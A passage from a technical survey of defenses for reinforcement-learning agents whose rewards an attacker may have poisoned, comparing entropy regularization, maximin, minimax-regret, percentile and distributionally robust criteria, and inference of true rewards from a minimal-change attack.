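which is the set that Brekelmans and colleagues derive. It is also what one gets by collecting the KL intervals in the table, scaled by $\tau$, for all possible policies. For any single policy, the interval set is a smaller region inside it that shares the same worst point.

In the worst case, the adversary changes the reward of action $a$ by $-\tau\ln(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_0(a\mid s))$. This lowers the rewards of actions the agent takes more often than the reference policy $\pi_0$ does and raises the rewards of those it takes less often. Brekelmans and colleagues computed these changes for an agent in a small grid world that earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping toward the pill and raises the rewards for stepping toward the water. When the agent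 follows the best regularized policy, these changes make all the actions in a state equally good.

The exponential limits the adversary more when it lowers rewards than when it raises them. The adversary cannot lower the reward of action $a$ by more than $\tau\ln(1/\pi_0(a\mid s))$. It also cannot lower the reference policy's average reward at all, because the condition implies $\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,u(a)\ge0$ by Jensen's inequality. A designer who relies on the guarantee from a KL penalty therefore assumes that the observed rewards do not overstate the reference policy's true average reward.

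### How an entropy-regularized agent fares against a simple attack

That assumption fails in the simplest kind of poisoning. In the one-state example, the observed rewards are 1 and 0.8, and $\gamma=0.9$. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau=0.5$ toward an even mixture of the two actions, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\tau}$, so it takes action 1 with probability 0.60. In the worst case over the set above, both rewards are 0.91 and the return is 9.1.

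Suppose an attacker inflated the first reward from 0.5 to 1 and left the second unchanged. The true rewards are lower on average than the observed ones, so they are outside the set for every value of $\tau$. The agent's true return is 6.2, below the supposed guarantee of 9.1.

The policy still has a weaker guarantee against this attack. Lowering every reward in the set by a constant $c$ reduces the worst-case return of every policy by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the same policy remains the best one. The lowered set contains the attacked rewards once $c$ reaches

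$$\tau\ln\Bigl(\tfrac12e^{0.5/\tau}+\tfrac12\Bigr)\approx0.31,$$

and the guarantee is then 6.0. Entropy regularization thus gives some protection against any bounded attack, but the size of the guarantee depends on the attack, which the designer usually does not know when choosing $\tau$.

A defender who knew that only the first reward was suspect would always take action 2 and earn 8. The regularized agent doesn't do this for any value of $\tau$. With an even reference policy, it takes action 1 at least half the time, because that action has the higher observed reward, so it earns at most 6.5. Changing the reference policy helps more than changing $\tau$. If $\pi_0$ takes action 2 with probability 0.9 and $\tau$ is still 0.5, the agent takes action 1 only 14% of the time and earns 7.6.

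The agent must also act randomly to get this protection. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) observe that many papers on maximum-entropy methods train a random policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. In this example, the deterministic version always takes action 1 and earns 5, the same as an agent with no regularization.

### Maximum-entropy learning as a game

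Eysenbach and Levine had already found a fixed set for Shannon entropy. It contains the reward functions

$$r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\ln q(a\mid s)$$

for every possible policy $q$. Their argument rests on a standard fact about entropy: the average of $-\ln q$ under the agent's policy $\pi$ is lowest when $q=\pi$, where it equals the entropy of $\pi$. The adversary's best choice of $q$ is therefore the agent's own policy, and the worst-case return is the ordinary return plus the entropy bonus.

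They illustrate this with two actions whose observed rewards are 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first with probability 0.73, and its worst-case reward over the set is about 2.31. This is higher than either observed reward because $-\ln q$ is never negative, so the adversary can only add to rewards.

The paper tests the result by running a maximum-entropy learner on ten five-armed bandit problems and scoring it on the worst rewards in the set. The learner converged to the best possible worst-case score. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the other's average past behavior, failed unless it could also see the rewards of the arms it had not pulled. The experiment confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence about poisoning, because the set contains only reward increases.

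Eysenbach and Levine extended the analysis to uncertain transitions in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). Derman and colleagues object that the paper treats rewards and transitions separately, which leaves it unclear how the policy would perform if an adversary controlled both. They also describe its result for transitions as weak and limited to specific sets.

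Brekelmans and colleagues criticize the reward set in the 2021 paper, which is their KL set without the reference policy:

$$\sum_a e^{-u(a)/\tau}\le1 .$$

The observed reward ($u=0$) does not meet this condition if there are at least two actions. The 2021 paper also concluded that stronger regularization can make a policy less robust, which Brekelmans and colleagues consider an artifact of leaving out the reference policy.

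Both oddities come from a constant difference between the two penalties. With $n$ actions, the Shannon penalty equals the KL penalty toward the uniform policy minus $\tau\ln n$. The two penalties lead to the same policy, but the Shannon set is the KL set with every reward raised by $\tau\ln n$. As $\tau$ grows, the KL set expands, but the upward shift outweighs the expansion, so the Shannon set shrinks. The KL set is therefore the one to use for determining which corruptions an entropy-regularized agent can withstand.

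### An adversary who pays for changes

A penalty can also limit the adversary. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, consider an adversary who may choose any bounded reward function but incurs a larger penalty the further that function is from the observed one. They prove that, under a mild continuity condition, maximizing any concave function of the occupancy measure is equivalent to solving a robust problem with such an adversary, where the shape of the concave function determines the penalty.

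For soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, the price of replacing the observed reward $\hat r$ with $r$ is

$$\tau\,\max_s\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_a e^{(\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a))/\tau}-1\Bigr).$$

The regularized policy's return per step under $r$ is at least its regularized value minus the attacker's penalty for the corruption. In the two-action example, the penalty for inflating the first reward by 0.5 is 0.43, so the total return is at least 4.8. The constant shift above gives a tighter bound of 6.0.

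This theorem is broader than the others. It applies to the visit penalty from a shared budget, and to imitation learning, where the agent has no reward and tries to match an expert's behavior. Derman and colleagues consider it a drawback that the theorem uses occupancy measures and so does not lead to a Bellman operator. This is no loss for coupled sets, because the Bellman equation gives the wrong answer for them.

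Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the reward function the adversary chooses. Other policies can also be optimal for that reward function without having the same guarantee, as in the earlier Euclidean example.

### Twice regularized MDPs and the timing test

If the transitions are uncertain too, the penalty depends on the state values as well as the policy. For Euclidean balls of radius $\alpha_s^r$ around the rewards and $\alpha_s^P$ around the transition probabilities at each state, Derman and colleagues obtain the penalty

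$$\|\pi_s\|_2\bigl(\alpha_s^r+\gamma\,\alpha_s^P\|v\|_2\bigr).$$

The resulting model is called a twice regularized MDP. Its convergence proof requires small transition radii. With 25 states and $\gamma=0.9$, each radius must be below about 0.022. The balls also include transition probabilities that do not sum to 1, so the policy may guard against transitions that could never occur. Later work excludes these but requires more computation.

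Derman and colleagues compared running times on a 5 by 5 grid in which one square gives a reward of 1, another gives a reward of 10, and reaching either ends the episode. Evaluating a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random took 0.02 seconds with regularization and 54.8 seconds with a solver that searched for the worst case at every step. Both methods gave the same values. Evaluation without robustness took 0.008 seconds. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with regularization and about 100 seconds or more with the solver.

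The test included uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards, so it does not measure the speedup for reward poisoning alone. Each reward had its own interval, so its worst case can be found without a solver. The radii were the same for every state-action pair, so in a task that never ended, the penalty would not have changed the best policy. The result is about speed and gives no evidence of better protection.

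Derman and colleagues also trained neural networks on Mountain Car and two other simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. A learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with regularization and 7.5 with explicit worst-case optimization. When they then changed physical properties such as gravity, the regularized agents performed about as well as the explicitly robust ones, and both usually did better than ordinary agents. Unlike the experiments by Gadot and colleagues, these tests changed the transitions but not the rewards.

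### When several agents share the environment

In a Markov game, several players act in the same environment, and each player's reward depends on everyone's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium is robust if each player judges its policies by their worst case over its own set of possible rewards.

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) extends the support-function theorem to these games. For state-rectangular sets, the robust equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of a game in which each player's objective includes a penalty. Because each reward is assigned to a combination of the players' actions, the penalty generally depends on the product of their action probabilities, so one player's policy affects another's penalty.

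Linear programming can quickly solve ordinary two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But when the rewards are uncertain, finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which has no known fast algorithm. This is true even if the game has one state and lasts one step, and each reward has its own interval, which is the easiest kind of uncertainty for a single agent.

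The robust game is hard to solve because each player prepares for a different reward table, so their worst-case rewards need not add up to zero even though their observed rewards do. In the proof, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie start from any two-player game, including one in which both players could gain by cooperating, and construct a zero-sum game with reward intervals whose worst cases reproduce the original payoffs. A fast method for the robust game would therefore solve the original game too.

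The problem becomes tractable again if each player's penalty splits into a part that depends only on its own policy and a part that depends only on its opponent's. A player can't influence the second part, so it doesn't affect the player's choice. The game is then equivalent to a zero-sum game with a separate regularizer for each player, which existing algorithms solve in polynomial time if the regularizers are strongly convex. Entropy penalties meet this condition, but the reward intervals that McMahan, Artiglio and Xie derive from them depend on the players' policies, as they do for a single agent.

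## Is the worst case the right thing to maximize?

Maximizing the worst case sometimes changes nothing. As noted earlier, it gives no protection if every reward may be wrong by up to the same amount $\alpha$, independently of the others. In the worst case, every reward is $\alpha$ lower than observed, and the entries of the occupancy measure sum to 1, so

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,r)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\langle d_\pi,\hat r\rangle-\alpha\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\Bigr]=J(\pi,\hat r)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

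The loss is the same for every policy, so the maximin policy is the one a naive agent would choose anyway. A defender who knows only that any score could be off by half a point can use this calculation to find how much they could lose, but not how to lose less. The maximin policy can differ from the naive one only if the defender knows something more specific, such as which rewards are easier to alter or the attacker's total budget.

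Tasks that end are different, because the reward afterwards is known to be exactly 0. Errors can lower the agent's reward by $\alpha$ only at the steps before the end, so a maximin agent has a reason to finish early.

### Minimizing regret instead

Another criterion compares each policy with the best one the agent could have chosen had it known the true reward. The regret of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $r$ is the difference between their returns, and a minimax-regret policy makes the largest possible regret as small as it can:

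$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Bigl[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',r)-J(\pi,r)\Bigr].$$

This is the regret of a fixed policy, unlike a bandit learner's regret, which accumulates as it learns. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) apply the criterion to MDPs whose designers cannot state the rewards precisely, and trace it to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. If the minimax regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$ under any admissible reward.

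In the one-state example with observed rewards of 1 and 0.8, if each could be off by up to 0.5, the true reward is between 0.5 and 1.5 for action 1 and between 0.3 and 1.3 for action 2. Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability $p$. Action 2 can be better by at most $1.3-0.5=0.8$, in which case the agent's regret per step is $0.8p$. Action 1 can be better by at most $1.5-0.3=1.2$, in which case its regret per step is $1.2(1-p)$. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret when these two amounts are equal, at $p=0.6$.

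| Policy | Worst regret per step | Guaranteed reward per step | Reward per step if nobody tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 (maximin) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.6 (minimax regret) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Always action 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With equal intervals, the maximin policy is the same for every radius, but the minimax-regret policy changes with it. If the radius $\alpha$ is at most 0.1, action 2 cannot be better than action 1, so the agent always takes action 1 and has no regret. For larger radii, it takes action 1 with probability $0.5+0.05/\alpha$, which approaches an even mixture as the observed rewards become less informative. If the agent knows only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, it mixes evenly and its worst regret is 0.5 per step, the lowest that the impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues allows. All policies tie under maximin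 in that case, as explained earlier.

A drawback of minimax regret is that an option the agent never takes can change its choice between the others. If we add a third action whose true reward could be anywhere from $-5$ to 1.2, the minimax-regret policy never takes it, but the agent might now regret missing a reward of 1.2. That regret is largest when the other two rewards are at their lowest, so the agent shifts toward action 1, which has the higher minimum, and takes it 90% of the time instead of 60%. A maximin agent would ignore the third action. An attacker who can add new listings to a website could therefore influence a regret-minimizing agent without changing any existing score.

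### Why regret is harder to compute

For a short list of candidate reward functions, minimax regret is almost as easy to compute as maximin. The defender first solves an ordinary MDP for each candidate $r_k$ to find $V_k$, the highest possible return per step. The defender then solves a linear program to find the occupancy measure $d$ that minimizes $\delta$ subject to $V_k-\langle d,r_k\rangle\le\delta$ for every $k$.

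Minimax regret is much harder to compute when the possible rewards form a polytope. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that computing a minimax-regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard, but also give algorithms that are efficient under favorable conditions. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the rewards, so its maximum is at a corner of the polytope. An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has 80 rewards, and if each has its own interval, the polytope has $2^{80}$ corners, about $10^{24}$. Under maximin, the adversary minimizes a linear function of the rewards, which linear programming can do without checking every corner.

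Regan and Boutilier's method alternates between two problems, so it doesn't have to list the corners. A linear program finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over a short list of reward functions. A second program searches the whole set for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret. If that regret is higher than the first program's value, the method adds the new reward function to the list and repeats. Otherwise, the policy has the lowest maximum regret over the whole set, and the method stops.

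The search is the slow part, because it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. In tests on random MDPs, exact computation was feasible only for small problems. Allowing fractional values for these variables made the method far faster, with an average error well below 10%. But this approximation gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, so a defender who relied on it could underestimate the possible loss.

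*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs (2012)* builds on another method by Regan and Boutilier, which first finds the policies that are optimal for at least one reward function. The new algorithm finds these policies without linear programming.

Regan and Boutilier doubt that a recursion over time steps would work, because it would let the adversary choose rewards independently at each step. The adversary wants low rewards where the agent goes and high ones where the agent's rival goes, but if both use the same state-action pair, both must get the same reward. However, *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* gives a Bellman equation for regret in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. Its algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent.

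### Using regret to decide what to check

Regret can also help a defender decide which rewards to audit. In Regan and Boutilier's method, a user answers whether a particular reward is at least some value, and each answer halves that reward's interval. The method picks rewards that have wide intervals and affect the value of either the current policy or the rival policy that would give the current one the most regret. It considers the rival because a reward the current policy never collects may show that the agent should have behaved differently.

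On 20 random MDPs with 50 rewards each, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The remaining intervals still had 68% of their original total length, so finding the policy did not require resolving most of the uncertainty.

In a larger test, a system had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. The same way of choosing questions, applied to maximin policies, covered 68% and left more regret. All the answers were truthful, so the experiments don't test what happens if the attacker can also falsify the answers.

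### Is maximin too cautious?

Maximin is often criticized because it can produce a policy that is mediocre under every admissible reward. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, add that designers often choose the set of admissible rewards ad hoc, and that the observed rewards may be close to the true ones, in which case performance on them deserves some weight. They propose maximizing a weighted average of the return on the observed rewards and the worst-case return. Their algorithm computes the best policies for all weights at once, so the designer can see the whole tradeoff before choosing.

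Xu and Mannor tested the tradeoff between expected and worst-case cost on a machine that an operator can either keep running or replace. When running costs were as expected, the policy that ignored uncertainty cost about 16.8 in total, and the maximin policy cost 18.8. In the worst case, they cost 29.3 and 25.7. The maximin policy therefore cost about 12% more under expected conditions and about 12% less in the worst case. When Xu and Mannor drew the running costs at random, the policies that gave most weight to expected costs did best on average but worse on measures that penalized large costs heavily.

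Their weighted average is itself a maximin objective, with a smaller admissible set. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the observed rewards, then because the return is linear in the rewards,

$$\lambda J(\pi,\hat r)+(1-\lambda)\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,r)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J\bigl(\pi,\ \lambda\hat r+(1-\lambda)r\bigr).$$

For a ball of radius $\alpha$, this is the maximin problem with radius $(1-\lambda)\alpha$. A defender who finds a maximin policy too cautious can therefore get any of these compromises by shrinking the ball, but the guarantee is then weaker if the attacker uses the full original radius. If the policy is too cautious because a rectangular set was used for a shared budget, the coupled set described earlier is a better remedy.

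### Adding probabilities

A defender who knows how likely different errors are can ignore the least likely ones. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study criteria that lie between optimism and pessimism. A percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest return $y$ that it will reach with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

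$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\bigl[J(\pi,r)\ge y\bigr]\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

They show that some versions of the problem, such as those with normally distributed rewards, can be solved efficiently and that others are highly intractable. If the errors are normal and independent and all have standard deviation $\sigma$, the 5% criterion gives the same policy as maximin over a shared Euclidean ball of radius about $1.64\sigma$. In the two-action example, a standard deviation of about 0.30 gives a radius of 0.5, so the agent uses the 65% mixture found earlier and has a 95% chance of a return of at least 5.61.

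Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem maximize the worst case over a confidence region, which addresses the complaint that designers choose the set arbitrarily. The resulting policies are more cautious than percentile policies. With 80 independent normal errors, a ball that contains the whole reward table with 95% probability needs a radius of about $10\sigma$, six times the radius above. The larger ball gives a guarantee for every policy at once, while the percentile criterion gives one only for the policy the agent will use.

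Distributionally robust methods require less exact knowledge. The defender specifies a set of possible reward distributions and maximizes the expected return under the worst of them. When only the rewards are uncertain, this again reduces to a maximin problem, because a policy's expected return depends only on the average reward at each state-action pair.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the distributions with nested sets, each containing the true parameters with at least a stated probability. Suppose the inflation of action 1 is at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9 and is never more than 0.5, while the reward of action 2 is accurate. The average inflation is then at most $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.5=0.14$. The expected return of action 1 is therefore at least 8.6, so the agent prefers it to action 2, which earns 8. A maximin agent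 that assumed an inflation of 0.5 would choose action 2.

*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) also allows non-overlapping sets and information about means and variances. This could describe a reward that is probably accurate but likely far off if someone has tampered with it. Both methods assume that the rewards at different states are independent, so they are not suited to an attacker who coordinates changes across states.

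*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) instead starts from one estimated distribution and considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of it. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For expected returns, this approach gives the same norm penalty on visit frequencies as in earlier sections. For percentiles, with suitable choices of distribution and distance, it gives the ordinary percentile problem with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

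### Can a defender know the odds of an attack?

Probabilities are easier to justify for accidental errors than for deliberate ones. Past audits may show how often sensors fail or what share of a website's reviews are fake. If thousands of sellers buy fake reviews for their own reasons, that share may be stable enough to plan with. But an attacker who targets one agent can study its defense and choose an attack the defender considered unlikely.

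Percentile criteria are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 3% chance that someone has inflated action 1 by 0.5, and otherwise trusts the rewards. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the defender can ignore the attack, so the agent always takes action 1 and expects a return of 10. If the attack happens, it gets 5. Lowering $\varepsilon$ below 3% would switch the agent to action 2, but that requires a good estimate of the probability of a rare and possibly unprecedented event.

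Maximin requires no such estimate, only a limit on what the attacker can change, and the guarantee holds whatever the attacker does within that limit. Finding the policy also often takes less computation, as the table shows.

| Criterion | What the agent is guaranteed | Computation with fixed transitions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A minimum return | One linear program for a list or polytope | Can sacrifice return on likely rewards |
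| Minimax regret | A maximum shortfall from the best policy | NP-hard in general | Can lower the minimum return |
| Percentile | A minimum return with a chosen probability | Fast for normal rewards, intractable in some other cases | No protection in the excluded cases |
| Distributionally robust | A minimum expected return | Polynomial time for nested sets under mild conditions | An average can hide a bad outcome |

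The choice between maximizing the minimum return and minimizing the maximum regret matters if the agent has to meet a fixed need. When both rewards may be off by up to 0.5, the maximin policy guarantees a return of 5.0 and the minimax-regret policy guarantees 4.2. An operator who needs at least 4.5 to cover costs should therefore choose the maximin policy, even though it might miss a much better option. But an operator has a reason to choose minimax regret if they can tolerate a low return and want to avoid missing that option.

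## What can a defender infer from the poisoned rewards themselves?

So far, the defender has had to know in advance which changes an attacker could make. Banihashem and colleagues instead derive the admissible set from the observed rewards. Their defender doesn't know a limit on the size of the attack, but does know that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make the agent adopt a target policy. Such an attack leaves a pattern in the rewards that the defender can use to work out what the true rewards might have been.

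### The attacker's problem

The attacker knows the whole MDP, including the true reward $r$. It picks a deterministic target policy $\pi_\dagger$ and a margin $\varepsilon>0$, and replaces $r$ with the reward function $r'$ that solves

$$\min_{r'}\ \|r'-r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d_{\pi_\dagger},r'\rangle\ \ge\ \langle d_\pi,r'\rangle+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every other deterministic policy } \pi .$$

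Each inner product is a return per step. The solution is the observed reward $\hat r$. The target policy is the only optimal policy under $\hat r$, so a naive agent adopts it, and the defender can identify it by solving the poisoned MDP.

An MDP with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. The attacker only needs to compare the target policy with its neighbors, the policies that differ from it in a single state, because a policy that outperforms all its neighbors by at least $\varepsilon$ also outperforms every other deterministic policy by at least $\varepsilon$. This gives $20\times3=60$ constraints.

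### An example with seven actions

Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the attack and the defense with one state and seven actions. Action 1 has a true reward of 10, action 7 has 9, and action 4 has 3. The other four actions earn too little to matter. The attacker wants the agent to take action 4 and uses a margin of 1.

If the attacker moves the reward of action 4 to $x$, it has to bring actions 1 and 7 down to $x-1$. The squared size of the attack is then

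$$(x-3)^2+(11-x)^2+(10-x)^2,$$

which is lowest at $x=8$. The agent therefore observes rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for actions 1, 4 and 7.

The defender sees only these observed rewards. Action 4 looks best, so it must be the target if there was an attack. The three changes must also add up to zero, because otherwise the attacker could have shifted all three by the same amount, kept the margins and made a smaller change. So if the attack lowered action 1 by $\alpha_1$ and action 7 by $\alpha_7$, it raised action 4 by $\alpha_1+\alpha_7$. The possible true rewards are

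$$7+\alpha_1,\qquad 8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7,\qquad 7+\alpha_7,$$

for any $\alpha_1,\alpha_7\ge0$. An agent that takes the three actions with probabilities $p_1$, $p_4$ and $p_7$ earns

$$7p_1+8p_4+7p_7+\alpha_1(p_1-p_4)+\alpha_7(p_7-p_4).$$

If the agent takes action 4 more often than action 1 or action 7, its worst case has no lower limit, because $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_7$ can be arbitrarily large. Otherwise the worst case is $\alpha_1=\alpha_7=0$, meaning that nobody attacked. The best policy takes action 4 as often as it can without exceeding either of the other two, which means taking all three actions equally often. This policy guarantees $22/3\approx7.33$. It earns the same amount on the true rewards, since $(10+3+9)/3=22/3$, while the naive agent earns 3.

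No policy can guarantee more than $22/3$. If all three true rewards had been $22/3$, the attacker would have produced the same observed rewards, and no policy could have earned more.

In this example, knowing the attacker's purpose helps the defender more than knowing the size of the attack. A defender who knew only that the attack changed the rewards by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{38}\approx6.2$ would take the worst case over all rewards within that distance of the poisoned ones. With these three actions, that defender could guarantee a reward of only about 3.8.

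In this example, though, an agent that always took action 1 would earn more than the maximin mixture. It would be guaranteed 7 and would actually earn 10. The mixture earns a third of a point more than that agent in the worst case, where there was no attack, but 2.67 points less when the attack is real.

### The possible true rewards in general

With several states, a change of action also changes where the agent goes next. Let $d_{s,a}$ be the occupancy measure of the neighbor that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise follows the target policy, and let

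$$g_{s,a}=d_{s,a}-d_{\pi_\dagger}.$$

The attacker's constraints then become $\langle g_{s,a},r'\rangle\le-\varepsilon$. To find the minimum of the squared distance, give each constraint a multiplier $\alpha_{s,a}\ge0$ and set the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\|r'-r\|_2^2+\sum_{s,a}\alpha_{s,a}\bigl(\langle g_{s,a},r'\rangle+\varepsilon\bigr)$$

to zero at $r'=\hat r$. This gives

$$r=\hat r+\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{tight}}\alpha_{s,a}\,g_{s,a}.$$

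A pair $(s,a)$ is tight if the target policy beats the corresponding neighbor by exactly $\varepsilon$ on the observed rewards. All other pairs have zero multipliers, because their constraints hold with slack and so do not affect the attacker's solution. Conversely, because the attacker's problem is convex, every reward function of this form would have led the attacker to $\hat r$.

The set of possible true rewards is therefore a cone with its tip at the observed reward. The set is usually coupled across states, because a single $g_{s,a}$ can have nonzero entries at many of them. In the seven-action example, the tight pairs are actions 1 and 7, and $g$ for action 1 has an entry of $1$ at action 1 and $-1$ at action 4.

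*Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* also assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. This makes the set of possible true rewards bounded as well as convex, so the minimax theorem applies. The paper extends the theorem to policies computed by certain neural networks, for agents that maximize their average reward and visit every state. The first layer of these networks must have more than twice as many units as there are states, which the paper calls impractical for large problems.

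Bounds on the true rewards can also make the worst case less severe. If the defender in the seven-action example knows that true rewards lie between 0 and 10, neither $\alpha_1$ nor $\alpha_7$ can exceed 3, so action 4 is worth at least 2. The equal mixture is still the best policy.

### The defense as a linear program

Under a reward function in the cone, a policy $\pi$ has a return per step of

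$$\langle d_\pi,r\rangle=\langle d_\pi,\hat r\rangle+\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{tight}}\alpha_{s,a}\,\langle d_\pi,g_{s,a}\rangle .$$

If any of the inner products in the sum is negative, the corresponding $\alpha_{s,a}$ can grow without limit and the worst case is minus infinity. If none is negative, the worst case is the return on the observed rewards. The maximin policy therefore comes from the linear program

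$$\max_d\ \langle d,\hat r\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d,g_{s,a}\rangle\ge0\ \text{ for every tight } (s,a),$$

where $d$ also has to satisfy the equations for occupancy measures given earlier. The resulting policy earns at least as much on the true rewards as on the observed ones. A defender can thus read off a guaranteed return without ever seeing the true rewards. The naive agent has no such assurance.

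The program always has a solution. The only negative entries of $g_{s,a}$ are for actions that the target policy takes, so a policy that never takes those actions meets every constraint. A defender can also use a cruder method that needs no linear program, which is to remove the target policy's action from every state and solve the ordinary MDP that remains. In the seven-action example, this means choosing action 1 or action 7.

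If actions don't affect transitions, the solution is as simple as in the one-state example. At each state, the agent chooses with equal probability among the target's action and all the tight actions, and its true return equals its observed return.

### How much depends on the attacker's cost

The attacker might not measure its changes by their Euclidean size. Banihashem and colleagues work out what the defender can achieve under other assumptions.

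| What the defender knows about the attacker's cost | Is some minimum return guaranteed? | Computing the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | No useful policy exists |
| It is an $L_p$ norm with unknown finite $p$ | Always | NP-hard |
| It is the largest single change | Not for some observed rewards | NP-hard |
| It is the Euclidean size | Always | Linear program |
| It is the total change | Always | Convex optimization |

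The first row covers attackers who don't care how much they change the rewards. Any true rewards could then have produced the observed ones, so the defender can infer nothing about the true rewards from what they observe.

An attacker that minimizes the largest change to any single reward can change other rewards by up to that amount without increasing the maximum. Suppose the agent observes rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attacker made the first action best by a margin of 1. The true rewards could be $1-x$, $x$, $-x$ and $-x$ for any positive $x$. The attacker had to widen the gap between the first two actions by $2x$, so it had to change at least one of their rewards by at least $x$. It could then raise the rewards of the last two actions by $x$ without increasing the largest change. The defender can't tell which of the last three actions had the true reward $x$, so it may be the one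 the agent takes least often, with probability $p\le1/3$. If the agent takes the first action with probability $p_1$, its expected true reward is $p_1+x(2p-1)$, which falls without limit as $x$ grows.

This example relies on an attacker who raises two rewards for no reason. A defender could rule it out by assuming that attackers make no pointless changes.

If the attacker minimizes the total change to the rewards, some observed rewards may be overstated by an unlimited amount, and the others cannot be overstated at all. The defender checks each state-action pair with a small linear program, forbids those whose rewards may be overstated, and solves an ordinary MDP with the rest.

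The guarantee can fail if the defender is wrong about which measure of change the attacker minimizes. In the seven-action example, an attacker who minimizes the total change in rewards could raise action 4 from 3 to 11, since no successful attack requires less total change. A defender who assumed the attacker minimized Euclidean distance would mix actions 1 and 4 equally, expecting 10.5, and earn 6.5. The right defense against this attacker takes action 1, which guarantees 10 and earns 10.

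The crude defense of never taking the target's actions avoids this problem. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for every $L_p$ norm with finite $p$, the attack never inflates the reward of a non-target action. Inflating it would only make the target harder to promote, so the attacker could succeed with a smaller change by leaving that reward alone. The crude defense therefore earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, even if the defender doesn't know the norm.

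Finding the best policy without knowing the norm is NP-hard. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions, into an MDP where even deciding whether the target policy is safe would solve the 3SAT problem.

### Guessing the attacker's margin

The linear program requires the margin $\varepsilon$, which the attacker doesn't reveal, but the defender can measure the smallest gap $\hat\varepsilon$ between the target policy and its neighbors on the observed rewards. If the attacker changed any rewards, the gap for at least one neighbor must equal the attacker's margin, so $\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon$. The defender can't tell from $\hat\varepsilon$ whether there was an attack.

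Banihashem and colleagues let the defender choose an upper limit $\varepsilon_D$ on the margins it considers plausible. If $\hat\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_D$, the defender treats the rewards as poisoned and solves the program with $\hat\varepsilon$. If $\hat\varepsilon>\varepsilon_D$, it concludes that the rewards are genuine and adopts the policy that is optimal under them.

Setting the threshold too low therefore removes the defense. In the seven-action example, where the observed gap is 1, a defender with a threshold of 0.5 takes action 4 and earns 3. Setting the threshold too high does no harm if there was an attack, because the defender uses the observed gap, not the threshold.

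A high threshold can lower the agent's reward when nobody attacked. If the true rewards are 7, 8 and 7, the defended agent earns $22/3$ instead of 8. Banihashem and colleagues give a similar case in which the true rewards are the original ones and the attacker's target, action 1, is already best by a margin of 1. The attacker has nothing to change, but a defender with a threshold of 2 mixes actions 1 and 7 and earns 9.5 instead of 10.

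With more states, this loss can be much larger than the margin. Suppose actions don't affect transitions and the agent spends a share $\mu(s)$ of its time in state $s$. An action in state $s$ is tight if its observed reward is $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$ below that of the target's action. If each of $n$ states has one tight action, mixing it equally with the target's action loses an average of $\varepsilon/2$ per step for each state, or $n\varepsilon/2$ per step in total.

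Genuine rewards are unlikely to produce so many exact ties, unless people chose them from a short list of round numbers. A defender could therefore treat the ties as evidence of an attack, but the threshold rule uses only the size of the smallest gap.

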